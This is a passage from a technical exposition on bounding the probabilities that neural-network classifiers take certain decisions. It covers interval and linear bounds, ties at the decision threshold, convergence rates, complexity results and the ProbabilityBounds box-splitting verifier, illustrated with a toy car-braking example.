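The other is interval separability. For any interval of output values, countably many boxes must fit inside the set of inputs that the function sends into that interval, and together fill all of it except a part with zero volume. For example, the function x1 − x2 and the interval [0.3, 1] give one of the two braking triangles. A few large squares fill most of the triangle, and smaller ones fill much of the strip left along the sloping side. Repeating this without end leaves only a part with zero area uncovered.

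Interval separability would be awkward to check directly, so Beutner and colleagues prove a simpler sufficient condition. A boxwise continuous function is interval separable if, for each output value, the set of inputs that produce exactly that value has zero volume. This condition closely resembles the premise that the decision boundary has probability zero, but it covers every threshold.

A third condition is that a program may use each random value at most once in each guard, once in each weight, and once in the returned result. The same value may appear in several of these places. In the pedestrian program, for example, each step length appears once in the test of whether the pedestrian has reached home and once in the total distance that the step counter records.

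The proof handles each path through the program separately. The guards along a path determine which traces follow it, and interval separability means boxes can fill this set of traces. The weight is continuous on each box, so the lower and upper sums approach the same integral as the boxes are divided more finely, as in the definition of a Riemann integral.

This theorem is weaker than the one about networks in one respect, because it shows that a good set of interval traces exists but gives no procedure guaranteed to find it. Even adding traces forever can leave some runs uncovered. Beutner and colleagues describe an infinite set of interval traces that covers, at draw i, the remaining runs whose drawn value exceeds e^(−1/i²). The fraction covered at each draw shrinks so quickly that about 19% of all runs are never covered.

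The set of interval traces may also have to be infinite. Finitely many are enough to bring the lower bound within ε, but the upper bound can remain infinite if the program's weights are unbounded. This difficulty does not arise in the car program, which has no observations. Its probabilities therefore sum to 1, so a lower bound on the probability of coasting gives an upper bound on the probability of braking.

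### Why s − s never resolves

Beutner and colleagues justify the single-use rule with the s − s program, whose guard s − s > 0 uses s twice. If s lies in [a, b], interval arithmetic gives s − s the range [a − b, b − a].

The double use of s is only part of the explanation. The computed range has width 2(b − a), which goes to zero as the cell shrinks, so the bounds are convergent. The premise about the boundary fails because the guard equals 0 for every s. Every input is therefore on the threshold, and P(g(x) = 0) is 1.

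The guard s − s + 0.1 > 0 also uses s twice, and its computed range on a cell [a, b] is [0.1 − (b − a), 0.1 + (b − a)]. The lower end is positive once the cells are narrower than 0.1, so eleven equal cells are enough to reduce U to zero. The single-use rule is therefore sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Repeated use makes the computed ranges too wide, but the excess shrinks with the cell, and it leaves cells undecided at every level of refinement only where the margin is exactly zero.

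Linear bounds like CROWN's would resolve even the original program. They keep s as a variable, so s − s becomes 0 × s and the range is [0, 0].

### What this means for networks

Almost every network breaks the single-use rule, since each neuron in its first layer normally takes every input. With 50 such neurons, each input appears at least 50 times in the guard. If the primitive functions are the individual sums and ReLUs, the theorem about whole programs does not apply to these networks. U can still go to zero, as it does in the running example, which breaks the rule with only two neurons.

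One remedy is to treat the whole network as a single primitive function, so that each input occurs once in the guard, as an argument of that function. The remaining conditions hold for ReLU networks, because the inputs that such a network maps into a given interval form finitely many regions with flat faces. Boxes can fill the inside of each region, and the faces have zero volume. But Beutner and colleagues define the interval version of a primitive function by its exact minimum and maximum on a box. Finding those values for a network is a hard search problem, and bound propagation exists largely to avoid it.

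The other remedy is to keep the bounds that are quick to compute and replace the single-use rule with the premises about the margin. For a guard that tests the output of a continuous network, the five-step proof of the theorem about networks works with loose bounds, however many times each input is used, as long as the output equals the threshold with probability zero. The theorem about programs allows such ties to have positive probability but needs exact ranges.

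### Flat regions

A ReLU network can produce a tie over a whole region of inputs. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, study networks with a single output, which they turn into yes-or-no classifiers by choosing a threshold t. They prove that the input space divides into finitely many flat-sided pieces, and that the network is an affine function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant) on each piece. The weights can all be zero on a piece, which makes the network constant there. If that constant equals t, the decision boundary includes the whole piece. This can happen for only finitely many thresholds because there are finitely many pieces.

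They also prove that almost all ReLU networks are "generic", in the sense that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of weights. Generic networks can still have flat regions. Each neuron switches on or off along a line (or, with more inputs, a hyperplane), and in a generic network these lines are in general position within each layer, so that two lines in a plane cross at a single point. The one-neuron network ReLU(x1 − x2) is generic, and it is exactly zero on half of the unit square. The running example is not generic, because both of its ReLUs switch along the line x1 = x2, but its margin, |x1 − x2| − 0.3, slopes everywhere, so no threshold gives it a tie of positive area.

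Ties at zero are rare for a different reason. The bias, a constant added in the last layer, shifts the whole margin up or down. With the other weights fixed, only finitely many bias values put a flat piece exactly at zero, so a trained network would have to hit one of them by coincidence. Some designs make such ties likely, however. If the output layer has no bias, both scores are exactly zero wherever every ReLU in the last hidden layer is off. The scores also tie at zero if they pass through a ReLU and both come out as zero.

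To see what a tie does to the bounds, replace the margin in the car program with

g = ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.3) − 0.3.

This margin is negative where x1 − x2 is below 0.3 and exactly zero everywhere else. The car brakes when g ≥ 0, so it brakes on a triangle of area 0.245, and P(harm) is 0.07795. On a small cell inside the triangle, interval arithmetic treats the two ReLU terms as unrelated and returns the range [−2h, 2h]. This range always contains negative numbers, so the cell is never resolved. As the grid becomes finer, U approaches 0.245, the interval for P(brake) approaches [0, 0.245], and the interval for P(harm) approaches [0.07795, 0.10].

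The car brakes on the entire triangle, so none of these stuck cells contains a change of decision, and better bounds can resolve them. Both ReLUs are on inside the triangle, so linear bounds reduce the margin to (x1 − x2) − (x1 − x2 − 0.3) − 0.3, which cancels to a range of [0, 0], and the cell is resolved as braking. The same holds for flat pieces of any ReLU network, because on small enough cells inside a piece every ReLU stays on or stays off, which makes linear bounds exact.

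This works in exact arithmetic. On a real computer, a verifier has to round lower ends down and upper ends up to remain sound, so a range that should be [0, 0] may come out as a tiny interval around zero, which leaves the cell unresolved again.

Ties are also common when the inputs are discrete. Suppose the sensors report in steps of 0.1, with all 121 pairs of readings equally likely. The readings differ by exactly 0.3 in 16 pairs, so P(g(x) = 0) is about 0.13 and the first premise fails. The undecided mass can still shrink to zero in principle, because the verifier reaches single pairs of readings after finitely many splits, and the computed range for a single pair is the exact margin. But the program that runs may behave differently from the one in the proof. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.7 − 0.4 comes out slightly below 0.3, so the car coasts where exact arithmetic would make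 it brake. Someone who proves a limit for the real-number version of the program has to account for such pairs separately.

### A boundary with positive probability and no flat region

Boetius and colleagues assume the network is Lipschitz continuous, meaning its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Lipschitz continuity alone does not guarantee that the boundary has probability zero, even if the margin is not constant on any interval near zero. The standard counterexample uses a fat Cantor set.

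Start with the interval [0, 1] and remove an open interval of length 1/4 from its middle. Remove an interval of length 1/16 from the middle of each of the two remaining pieces, then one of length 1/64 from the middle of each of the four pieces left, and so on forever. The removed lengths add up to 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. The set K of points never removed therefore has total length 1/2, but it contains no interval, because every piece loses its middle at the next step.

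Now let x be uniform on [0, 1] and let the margin be g(x) = −(distance from x to K). The margin changes by at most as much as x does. It is zero on K and negative elsewhere, so the car brakes with probability 1/2. No cell of positive width lies entirely inside K, so the verifier can never prove braking, though it can prove coasting in the gaps. U therefore decreases to a limit of 1/2, and the interval for P(brake) approaches [0, 1/2].

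Unlike in the flat triangle example, even exact ranges fail here, because every cell that meets K at more than an endpoint contains both decisions, however small the cell is.

An ordinary network cannot have such a margin. A ReLU network has finitely many flat-sided pieces, so its ties form finitely many flat-sided regions. A network with tanh activations computes an analytic function, and the zeros of an analytic function have zero volume unless the function is zero everywhere. The example shows that the argument depends on the network's structure, since neither Lipschitz continuity nor convergent bounds would be enough without it.

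Neither theorem covers the Cantor margin, for related reasons. The theorem about networks requires the boundary to have probability zero, but here it has probability 1/2. The theorem about programs does not apply because the margin is not interval separable, since no collection of boxes fills K.

Cantor sets also show why the second theorem requires that composing primitive functions always give another function that meets its requirements. Beutner and colleagues point out that an earlier completeness proof by Beutner and Ong wrongly assumed this. Composing two functions that meet the requirements can give one that doesn't. For example, a continuous, strictly increasing function can map [0, 1] onto itself and K onto an ordinary Cantor set, which has length zero. The distance to the ordinary Cantor set is interval separable, because the points at distance zero can be ignored. But applying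 the first function and then taking this distance gives a function that is zero exactly on K, where half of the probability lies.

### Moving the threshold

Boetius and colleagues suggest avoiding ties by testing g(x) ≥ ε instead of g(x) ≥ 0, for some small ε > 0 at which the boundary has probability zero. They argue that such an ε exists because a network has only finitely many flat regions. In fact one exists for any margin g, because the sets where g(x) = t are disjoint for different values of t, so their probabilities sum to at most 1. At most ten thresholds can have a boundary of probability 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have one of 0.01 or more, and so on. Only countably many thresholds therefore have a boundary with positive probability, so ε can be chosen as close to zero as one likes.

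The shifted program satisfies the premise, but it is a different program. With the flat margin above, the car never brakes if the test is g ≥ ε, because g is never positive, so P(harm) rises from 0.07795 to 0.10 however small ε is. In general, tightening the test changes the probability of braking by at least P(g(x) = 0). The change vanishes as ε goes to zero only if that probability is zero.

Shifting the threshold down avoids the jump but can be unsafe. With the test g ≥ −0.01, the car brakes whenever x1 − x2 is at least 0.29, which happens with probability 0.252, and P(harm) is 0.0773. A verifier can then prove that P(harm) is at most 0.0775 for the shifted program, although the original program exceeds that limit.

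Tightening the test is safe here because any input that passes the stricter test also passes the original one, so a lower bound on the probability of braking in the shifted program also holds for the original. The bound can be very pessimistic, since it counts every tie as coasting. An engineer who controls the code can do better by shipping the program with the shifted threshold, so that the bounds apply directly to the deployed car.

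### Almost decidable sets

Computable analysis studies what computers can do with real numbers that they receive only as increasingly accurate approximations. In this setting, no program can decide for every real number x whether x ≥ 0. If x is exactly zero, every approximation is also compatible with a slightly negative number, so the program can never safely answer "yes".

Researchers therefore use a weaker notion. Given a probability distribution, a set A is almost decidable if a program can list boxes inside A and boxes outside A that together cover everything except a set of probability zero. The program may run forever on inputs that no box covers, but a random input is almost surely covered. If the program can also compute the probability of each box, it can compute the probability of A to any accuracy by adding up the probabilities in both lists until the uncovered remainder is small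 enough.

Refinement produces exactly these two lists, one of cells where the car brakes and one of cells where it coasts. When U goes to zero, the verifier has shown that the set of braking inputs is almost decidable. Beutner and colleagues use nearly the same notion, in which boxes fill a set except for a remainder of zero volume, but they require only that the boxes exist, not that a program can list them.

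The two kinds of failure also differ in whether exact ranges would fix them. An input is an edge point if both decisions occur arbitrarily close to it. With exact ranges, a continuous margin, and inputs that have a probability density, U would converge to the probability that an input is an edge point. Every edge point has margin zero, but a point with margin zero need not be an edge point. In the flat example, the edge points form the line x1 − x2 = 0.3, which has zero area, and the rest of the triangle is unresolved only because interval arithmetic overestimates the ranges. In the Cantor example, every point of K is an edge point, so U cannot fall below 1/2 for any method that gives one verdict per cell.

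### The gap is always known

Neither theorem specifies how long refinement takes. An engineer can still decide when to stop, because the verifier computes U at every step, and U determines the width of its intervals whether or not the premises hold. In the running example, an engineer who needs P(harm) to within 0.001 can stop as soon as U is below 0.011.

The current value of U does not show what limit U will approach. In the Cantor example, if the cells follow the gaps, U is 0.75, then 0.625, then 0.5625, which could easily be mistaken for a sequence converging to zero. The unresolved cells give better evidence. If a cell still has a large probability when its computed range is already a tiny interval around zero, a tie is the likely cause, and the engineer can try linear bounds or a different threshold before refining further.

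## How fast the undecided mass shrinks

How fast U shrinks depends most on the number of inputs. It also depends on how much probability lies where the margin is close to zero and how wide the verifier's margin ranges are.

### A bound from the density of the margin

Suppose that on every cell of side h the verifier computes a margin range of width at most W·h, where W is a constant. Interval arithmetic has such a constant for any ReLU network. Now take an unresolved cell. Its range contains zero, and because the bounds are valid, it also contains g(x) for every input x in the cell. Two numbers in the same range differ by at most its width, so |g(x)| ≤ W·h throughout the cell. All the undecided mass therefore lies where the margin is small:

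U ≤ P(|g(x)| ≤ W·h).

The margin of a random input usually has a probability density at values near zero. Let ρ be the density at zero. For small h, the right-hand side is about 2W·h·ρ, so halving the side of the cells roughly halves the bound.

In the running example, |x1 − x2| has density 2(1 − t) at t, so ρ = 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. The ranges have width 2h, so W = 2 and the bound is 5.6h. The actual U is about half the bound, 2.8h, because the bound includes every input with a margin between −2h and 2h, and some of these inputs lie in resolved cells. An input on the boundary is always in an unresolved cell, an input with margin h is in one about half the time, and an input with margin 2h almost never is. The interval for P(harm) has width 0.09 × U, or about 0.25h.

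*Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (Bernard, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) proves the same kind of bound for a different problem. An engineer wants the probability that the output of a computationally intensive simulation exceeds a threshold, and can run the simulation only at chosen points. The engineer also knows a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the output can change. One run at the centre of a cell of side h determines the output on the whole cell to within L·h/2, and the cell is resolved if that range does not include the threshold.

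This rule works well on the car program. With L = 2, the margin at the centre of cell C is −0.3 and can rise by at most 0.25 inside the cell, so the car coasts everywhere in the cell. Interval arithmetic could not prove this. But L must hold over the whole input space, and for a deep network the provable constant may be far larger than the true slope near the boundary.

The estimate 2W·h·ρ also breaks down if the margin flattens out as it reaches zero. For example, if x is uniform on [0, 1] and the margin is g(x) = (x − 0.5)³, the probability that |g| is at most δ is 2δ^(1/3), so the density at zero is infinite. The steepest slope is 0.75, at the ends of the interval, so L = 0.75. With 1,000 equal cells, the centre rule leaves U at about 0.14, whereas computing the exact range of g on each cell leaves one cell undecided, with mass 0.001. To make U ten times smaller, the centre rule needs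 cells a thousand times narrower. Bernard and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the region where the output is within δ of the threshold has a volume of at most M·δ, for some constant M.

### From density to boundary area

The density ρ has a geometric meaning. The inputs with |g| ≤ δ form a thin layer around the decision boundary, and the layer is thick where the margin changes slowly and thin where it changes quickly. Its thickness at a boundary point is about 2δ/|∇g|, where |∇g| is the steepness of the margin there. Adding up the layer's mass over the boundary gives the coarea formula,

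ρ = ∫ f(x)/|∇g(x)| dS,

where f is the density of the inputs and the integral runs over the boundary. In the car program f is 1, the two boundary segments have a total length of 1.4 × √2 = 1.98, and the steepness is √2 everywhere, so ρ is again 1.4. Multiplying both scores by 100 divides ρ by 100 and multiplies W by 100, which leaves the bound unchanged.

If the ranges are exact, the steepness cancels. Over a small cube of side h, a nearly linear margin varies by h times the sum of its absolute slopes along the axes. To first order this gives

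U ≈ h × ∫ f(x) × s(x) dS,

where s(x) is the sum of the absolute slopes divided by the steepness. This ratio is 1 where the boundary is parallel to a face of the cells and at most √d where it cuts diagonally through them, d being the number of inputs. In the example it is √2, and 1.98 × √2 gives 2.8.

For uniform inputs, the integral above can be found more simply by counting boundary crossings. It equals the average number of times a random line parallel to an axis crosses the boundary, summed over the axes. This is because the area of a small piece of boundary times the size of one component of its unit normal is the area of its projection along that axis. In the car program, a line with x2 fixed crosses the boundary at x1 = x2 − 0.3 and x1 = x2 + 0.3 when these points lie in the square, which gives 1.4 crossings on average. The other axis also contributes 1.4, so the total is 2.8. An engineer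 could estimate this total by running the classifier along random lines before starting the verifier, and use it to predict roughly how small the cells must be.

### Counting the cells

If the verifier splits only the unresolved cells, each into four quarters, the car program with exact ranges gives:

| Side h | Cells evaluated | Cells left unresolved | U | 2.8h | Cells in a uniform grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
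| 1/2 | 4 | 4 | 1.000 | 1.400 | 4 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 10 | 0.625 | 0.700 | 16 |
| 1/8 | 40 | 22 | 0.344 | 0.350 | 64 |
| 1/16 | 88 | 46 | 0.180 | 0.175 | 256 |
| 1/32 | 184 | 90 | 0.088 | 0.088 | 1,024 |

All five levels together take 332 evaluations. Interval arithmetic would take 16 more because it has to split the four diagonal cells of the 4 × 4 grid. The saving over a uniform grid grows with depth. At h = 1/256, after 2,836 evaluations, the verifier brings U below 0.011, which bounds P(harm) to within 0.001. A uniform grid with cells of that size has 65,536 cells.

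With d inputs, each cell has volume h^d, so for uniformly distributed inputs there are U/h^d unresolved cells. Since U is proportional to h, this number grows like h^−(d−1). A uniform grid needs h^−d cells, so splitting only where necessary reduces the number of cells by a factor of 1/h. The exponent d − 1 is the dimension of the boundary, which the small cells have to cover. Making U ten times smaller takes about 10 times as many cells with two inputs, 10,000 times as many with five, and a billion times as many with ten.

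The absolute number of unresolved cells is just as discouraging. If a classifier with five inputs also had U ≈ 2.8h, it would leave about 12 billion cells unresolved at h = 1/256. With ten inputs, it would leave about 10^22.

Loose bounds require more extra cells as the number of inputs grows. If the margin ranges are r times as wide, the verifier needs cells r times as narrow to reach the same U, which means r^d times as many cells for d inputs. For example, adding 5 × ReLU(x1 + 1) to the margin in the car program and subtracting it again changes no decision, but interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately, so U rises from 2.8h to 16.8h. Reaching the original U then takes cells 6 times as narrow, and 36 times as many of them. With ten inputs, ranges twice as wide as necessary require 1,024 times as many cells. This is why linear bounds can be worth their extra computation. Even with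 linear bounds, however, the straddling cells remain undecided, and their mass is proportional to h when the boundary is in general position.

### An optimal rate, and what it is optimal for

Bernard and colleagues prove a bound by counting cells. For d ≥ 2 inputs, the width of their interval after n runs of the simulation is at most a constant times n^(−1/(d−1)). With one input, the boundary usually consists of a few points, so a fixed number of runs halves the interval and its width shrinks exponentially.

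The constant can be very pessimistic. In the one-input numerical example, the failure probability is about 0.0021. After four rounds of splitting, the lower bound was 0.0013 and the interval was 0.0022 wide, but the formula in the proof cannot guarantee a width below about 0.148. That bound is loose because it multiplies by the highest input density anywhere, while the boundary in the example lies in the tail of a bell curve, where the density is low. The coarea formula avoids this loss because it uses the density on the boundary. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (2024) found no application of the method beyond this example.

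They also prove that no method can achieve a better rate under the same assumptions. The argument starts from a function that is zero on one face of the unit cube and negative everywhere else, so its probability of exceeding zero is 0.

1. Let a method evaluate the function at any n points.
2. Divide the inputs next to the face into 2n small cubes. At least n of them contain none of the evaluated points.
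3. Inside each of these empty cubes, raise the function by a small pyramid, high enough to make it positive near the centre.
4. The new function has the same values at all n points and still satisfies the assumptions, with constants that do not depend on n. But the probability of exceeding zero is now at least a constant times n^(−1/(d−1)).

The method sees the same values in both cases, so it must return the same interval, and that interval has to contain both probabilities.

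The proof covers methods that use only the function's values at points and a few general constants. A verifier that reads a network's weights has much more information. It could prove that no pyramids exist between the evaluated points, and it can exploit this with cells that follow the network's flat pieces.

Cells don't have to be cubes either. If a ten-input classifier decides by whether x1 is above 0.3, a verifier that cuts only along x1 halves U with every cut, as it would if x1 were the only input. The exponent d − 1 is a fair guide when the margin depends on all the inputs to a similar degree, but it is too pessimistic when a few inputs determine most decisions.

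Random sampling is not sound, but its error shrinks like n^(−1/2) for any number of input variables. Partitioning therefore converges faster with two input variables, at the same rate with three, and more slowly with four or more. The two methods can also be combined. When the mass of each cell has no closed form, Bernard and colleagues estimate it from N random inputs. This adds an error of order 1/√N and requires no further simulation runs, but the resulting interval is no longer sound.

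### How large a boundary can be

U is roughly h times a weighted boundary area, and for simple decision regions that area does not grow rapidly with the number of inputs.

Most known results concern inputs whose coordinates are independent standard normal variables. The Gaussian surface area of a region is the probability that an input falls in a thin layer just outside it, divided by the layer's thickness. Equivalently, it is the integral of the normal density over the region's boundary, which is the coarea integral for a margin of steepness 1. A half-space, the set of inputs on one side of a flat boundary, has a Gaussian surface area of at most 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 for any number of coordinates, and it reaches this maximum when the boundary passes through the centre of the distribution.

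For an intersection of k half-spaces, adding up the faces gives a Gaussian surface area of at most 0.399k. Fedor Nazarov found a much better bound for large k, √(2 ln k) + 2, which is about 5.7 for a thousand half-spaces and 7.3 for a million. *Gaussian Approximation of Convex Sets by Intersections of Halfspaces* (2023) states this bound, citing Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio. The coasting region in the car program is an intersection of two half-spaces. If the two sensor readings were independent standard normals instead of uniform, its Gaussian surface area would be 0.78.

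Keith Ball proved that any convex region in d dimensions has a Gaussian surface area of at most 4d^(1/4). The best current bound, due to Martin Raič and given in Nadimpalli and Pascale's *On the Maximal Gaussian Perimeter of Convex Sets, Revisited* (2025), is √(2/π) + 0.59(d^(1/4) − 1). With 10,000 inputs, this bound is 6.1, while Ball's is 40.

Nazarov showed that some convex regions do have a surface area of about 0.29d^(1/4) or more when d is large. He intersected a huge number of randomly oriented half-spaces whose faces all lie at distance d^(1/4) from the centre. Nadimpalli and Pascale found a shorter proof. Enlarging such a region by a factor of 1 + t moves every face outward by t·d^(1/4), so the region's probability grows at a rate of d^(1/4) times its surface area. They calculate this growth rate directly, find that it averages at least about 0.29√d for a suitable number of half-spaces,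 and divide by d^(1/4) to bound the surface area.

A fourth root is negligible next to h^−(d−1). For these regions, many inputs make the problem hard because covering the boundary takes many cells, even though its area is modest.

Neural networks can have much more complicated boundaries. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes a construction by Matus Telgarsky in which a network with one input and 3m + 4 neurons computes a zigzag with 2^m teeth, so 34 neurons produce 1,024 teeth. A threshold at half the height of the teeth would change the decision 2,048 times, and no cell wider than 1/2048 of the input range could be resolved. But most of the teeth disappeared when Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases.

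They then studied networks with random weights, as at the start of training, and measured the activation boundaries, where some neuron switches on or off and the slope of the output changes. Under mild conditions on the weights, the average area of these boundaries per unit of volume is proportional to the number of neurons. So is the average number of linear pieces along a line through the input space, which is far below the exponential maximum. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) points out that this average does not depend on how the neurons are arranged in layers. In networks trained to recognise handwritten digits with 95–98% accuracy, the number of pieces along lines through the origin and a training image stayed close to the number of neurons throughout training. This last result is an observation on one simple task, not a theorem.

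A classifier's decision can change where no neuron switches, so its activation boundaries are not its decision boundaries. In the car program, the neurons switch along x1 = x2, while the decision changes along x1 − x2 = ±0.3. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that two inputs are unlikely to get different labels if they are closer together than the typical distance to an activation boundary. But the car coasts at (0.5, 0.25) and brakes at (0.5, 0.15), although no neuron switches between them.

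Still, their count of linear pieces along lines does limit the decision boundary. On each piece, the margin along the line is linear and can change sign at most once, so a line crosses the decision boundary at most as many times as it has pieces. With the line-crossing formula, this means that for uniform inputs, exact ranges and a random network, U is on average at most about a constant times the product of h, the number of inputs and the number of neurons. *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* (Tseran and Montúfar, 2021) directly bounds the expected area of the decision boundary for networks whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, and gives a corresponding result for ReLU networks. It also shows that particular choices of weights can make the decision boundary cut through most of the network's pieces, so neither result guarantees a small boundary for a particular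 network.

### Mass that must lie near the boundary

The probability near a boundary also has a lower limit. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality as its main tool. The inequality applies to inputs with independent standard normal coordinates. Let Φ(a) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. If a region has probability Φ(a), the inputs within distance η of it, including the region itself, have probability at least Φ(a + η). Equality holds when the region is a half-space.

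Suppose a classifier gives each of two labels to half of all inputs. Then a = 0, and the inputs within distance 1 of the first region have a probability of at least Φ(1) = 0.841. The region itself accounts for 0.5, so at least 34% of the total mass lies on the other side within one standard deviation of the boundary. By symmetry, the same holds on the first side, for a total of at least 68%. A distance of 1 is tiny when inputs have many coordinates, since with 10,000 coordinates two random inputs are typically about 141 apart.

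This limits robustness certificates, which prove that the decision stays the same everywhere within a radius r of an input. With two equally likely labels, at least 68% of inputs have no valid certificate of radius 1, regardless of how well the network was trained or how good the verifier is. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) surveys several results that use this inequality to link a classifier's ordinary errors to its weakness against small deliberate changes to the input.

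The inequality does not directly limit a partition into boxes. Suppose the label depends only on the sign of x1. Then two boxes, one for each sign, resolve every input, so U is zero even though 68% of inputs are within distance 1 of the boundary. A resolved cell must lie on one side of the boundary, but it does not have to contain a ball of fixed radius around each of its inputs, so an input can be right next to the boundary.

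The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that half-spaces have the smallest Gaussian surface area for their probability, so a region of probability 0.5 has a surface area of at least 0.399. If a grid of side h is not lined up with the region's boundary, the undecided mass U is therefore about 0.4h or more, even with exact ranges. This minimum is smaller for rare decisions, but it shrinks more slowly than the probability. A region of probability 0.01 has a surface area of at least 0.027, so U is at least about 2.7h times the probability that the verifier is trying to bound. For a region of probability 0.0001, the factor is about 4h.

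### Exact counting is #P-complete

The optimality proof of Bernard and colleagues doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the weights, but such a verifier faces a different obstacle. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that counting the inputs that violate a given property is #P-complete, which is the result Boetius and colleagues cite. The proof assumes that inputs take discrete values, as they do on any computer. In the car program, the inputs counted could be the pairs of readings on which the car coasts.

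#P is the class of counting problems in which a computer can quickly check any single solution. A standard example is counting the true-or-false assignments that make a logical formula true. Researchers had already shown how to translate such a formula into a ReLU network that has a violating input exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. Marzari and colleagues observed that the translation pairs each such assignment with exactly one violating input. A fast method for counting violating inputs in any network would therefore give a fast method for every problem in #P. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

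The exact method repeatedly halves the input space until every piece contains only violations or no violations. In a small illustration with two inputs in steps of 0.01, it finds 8,951 violations among 10,201 inputs, or 87.7%. On random networks with 64 hidden neurons, it finished in a few hours with two inputs but hit a 24-hour limit on every network with five or ten. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that approximate counting became the usual response.

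The theorem is about the worst case, and its proof uses networks that encode logic problems. It does not imply that any particular trained network is hard, and the difficulty arises as the networks grow. If the numbers of inputs and layers stay fixed, the number of linear pieces in a ReLU network grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. Adding up the pieces exactly then takes polynomial time, though the exponent rises quickly with the number of inputs.

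The theorem also concerns the exact count, whereas a verifier usually needs only a narrow interval. Suppose a formula with 50 variables is true for a single assignment. In the matching network, at most one input in 2^50 (about one in 10^15) is a violation. Missing it would change the exact count, but this would matter only to someone who must prove that harm is impossible, not to an engineer who needs the probability to within 0.01. Deciding whether any violation exists is NP-complete. So unless P = NP, no sound method can be fast on every network if it must always return a positive lower bound when violations exist and an upper bound of zero when they do not.

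## Refining by splitting the input space into boxes

A verifier that returns an interval instead of an exact probability can keep splitting unresolved boxes until the interval is narrow enough. Boetius and colleagues based their ProbabilityBounds procedure on this idea.

### One round of ProbabilityBounds

The procedure keeps a list of unresolved boxes, along with a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u on the probability that the margin is at least zero. It starts with one box, the whole input space, and with ℓ = 0 and u = 1. Each round then goes as follows:

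1. Select the N boxes with the largest probability. N is the batch size, chosen so that the hardware can work on many boxes at once.
2. Compute a margin range for each selected box with CROWN.
3. If a range lies entirely at or above zero, add the box's probability to ℓ and drop the box from the list. If it lies entirely below zero, subtract the probability from u and drop the box.
4. Report ℓ and u.
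5. Cut each selected box that is still unresolved in two, and put both halves on the list.

The boxes on the list always have a total probability of u − ℓ, which is the undecided mass U. The bounds are sound after every round. The verifier doesn't need to store the resolved boxes because the two running totals already account for them.

In the car program, CROWN reaches the same verdicts as exact ranges. With cuts that alternate between x1 and x2, the procedure bounds 1, 2, 4 and then 8 boxes without resolving any. The next 16 boxes form the 4 × 4 grid and bring U down to 0.625 after 31 evaluations. Ten boxes remain, and the verifier cuts each of them along x1. In the right half of the box with x1 in [0.5, 0.75] and x2 in [0, 0.25], for example, the readings differ by at least 0.375, so the car always brakes there. Four of the ten boxes have such a half, and each half has probability 1/32,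 so U falls to 0.5 and the upper bound on P(harm) falls from 0.0888 to 0.0775. A cut along x2 then produces the 8 × 8 grid, with U = 0.344 after a total of 83 evaluations.

Cutting every box into quarters reaches the same grid after 61 evaluations, slightly fewer than halving needs. But with ten inputs, cutting every side at once turns one box into 1,024, even if only one of the cuts was useful. Halving lets the verifier choose which side to cut.

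Some questions, such as demographic parity, involve several probabilities. PV, the full verifier, runs one copy of ProbabilityBounds for each probability and combines the intervals after every round. It stops as soon as the combined interval is enough to answer the question, which may happen while U is still large.

### Choosing which side to cut

The simplest rule cuts the box's longest side. Because it ignores the network, it can waste cuts. Suppose the car brakes when x1 ≥ 0.3, regardless of x2, and the box has x1 in [0.1, 0.4] and x2 in [0, 1]. The longest side is x2, but cutting it leaves both halves with the same margin range as before, [−0.2, 0.1].

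The BaBSB rule, which Boetius and colleagues adapted from earlier work on ordinary network verification, tries each cut before choosing one. It halves the box along each input in turn and computes margin ranges for the two halves with interval arithmetic, which takes far less time than CROWN. The cut's score is the larger of two numbers: the higher of the two lower ends, and the negative of the lower of the two upper ends. In the example, cutting x1 at 0.25 gives the ranges [−0.2, −0.05] and [−0.05, 0.1], and a score of 0.05. Cutting x2 scores −0.1, so the rule cuts x1, which has the higher score. A positive score means that interval arithmetic already resolves at least one of the halves.

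BaBSB relies on interval arithmetic, which can be so loose in a deep network that all scores are nearly meaningless. The implementation rounds the scores to four decimals and breaks ties at random, since otherwise it might keep cutting the same input. The convergence proof does not cover this greedy rule, so there is also a mixed rule that cuts the longest side every k-th time.

Boetius and colleagues compared the rules on 18 small fairness problems, with a limit of 15 minutes each. BaBSB solved all 18, as did the mixed rule with k = 10, which took slightly longer on each. The longest-side rule solved 8, although it was the fastest on four easy ones. Much of its failure is probably due to comparing inputs in different units, such as a person's age in years and yearly capital gain in dollars. With interval arithmetic instead of CROWN as the bounding method, PV with BaBSB solved 14 problems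 and was slower on every one.

### Unbounded, discrete and correlated inputs

A normally distributed input can take any value, so the first box has infinite sides. ProbabilityBounds cuts each infinite side at 0. It then cuts [0, ∞) at 1, [1, ∞) at 2, [2, ∞) at 4, and so on, doubling each time. It cuts the negative values in the same way. For a standard normal input, the piece above 1 has probability 0.16, the piece above 2 has 0.023, and the piece above 4 has about 0.00003. The unbounded piece soon has so little probability that the selection rule stops picking it. It remains part of U, so the bounds stay sound.

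When the verifier halves the range of a whole-number input such as age, it rounds the endpoints, so [17, 30] becomes [17, 23] and [24, 30]. A categorical input such as type of employer is usually encoded as one number per category, with exactly one equal to 1 and the rest 0. A cut on one of these numbers separates that category from all the others. After enough cuts, one box has 0 for every category, and the verifier discards it because it has probability zero.

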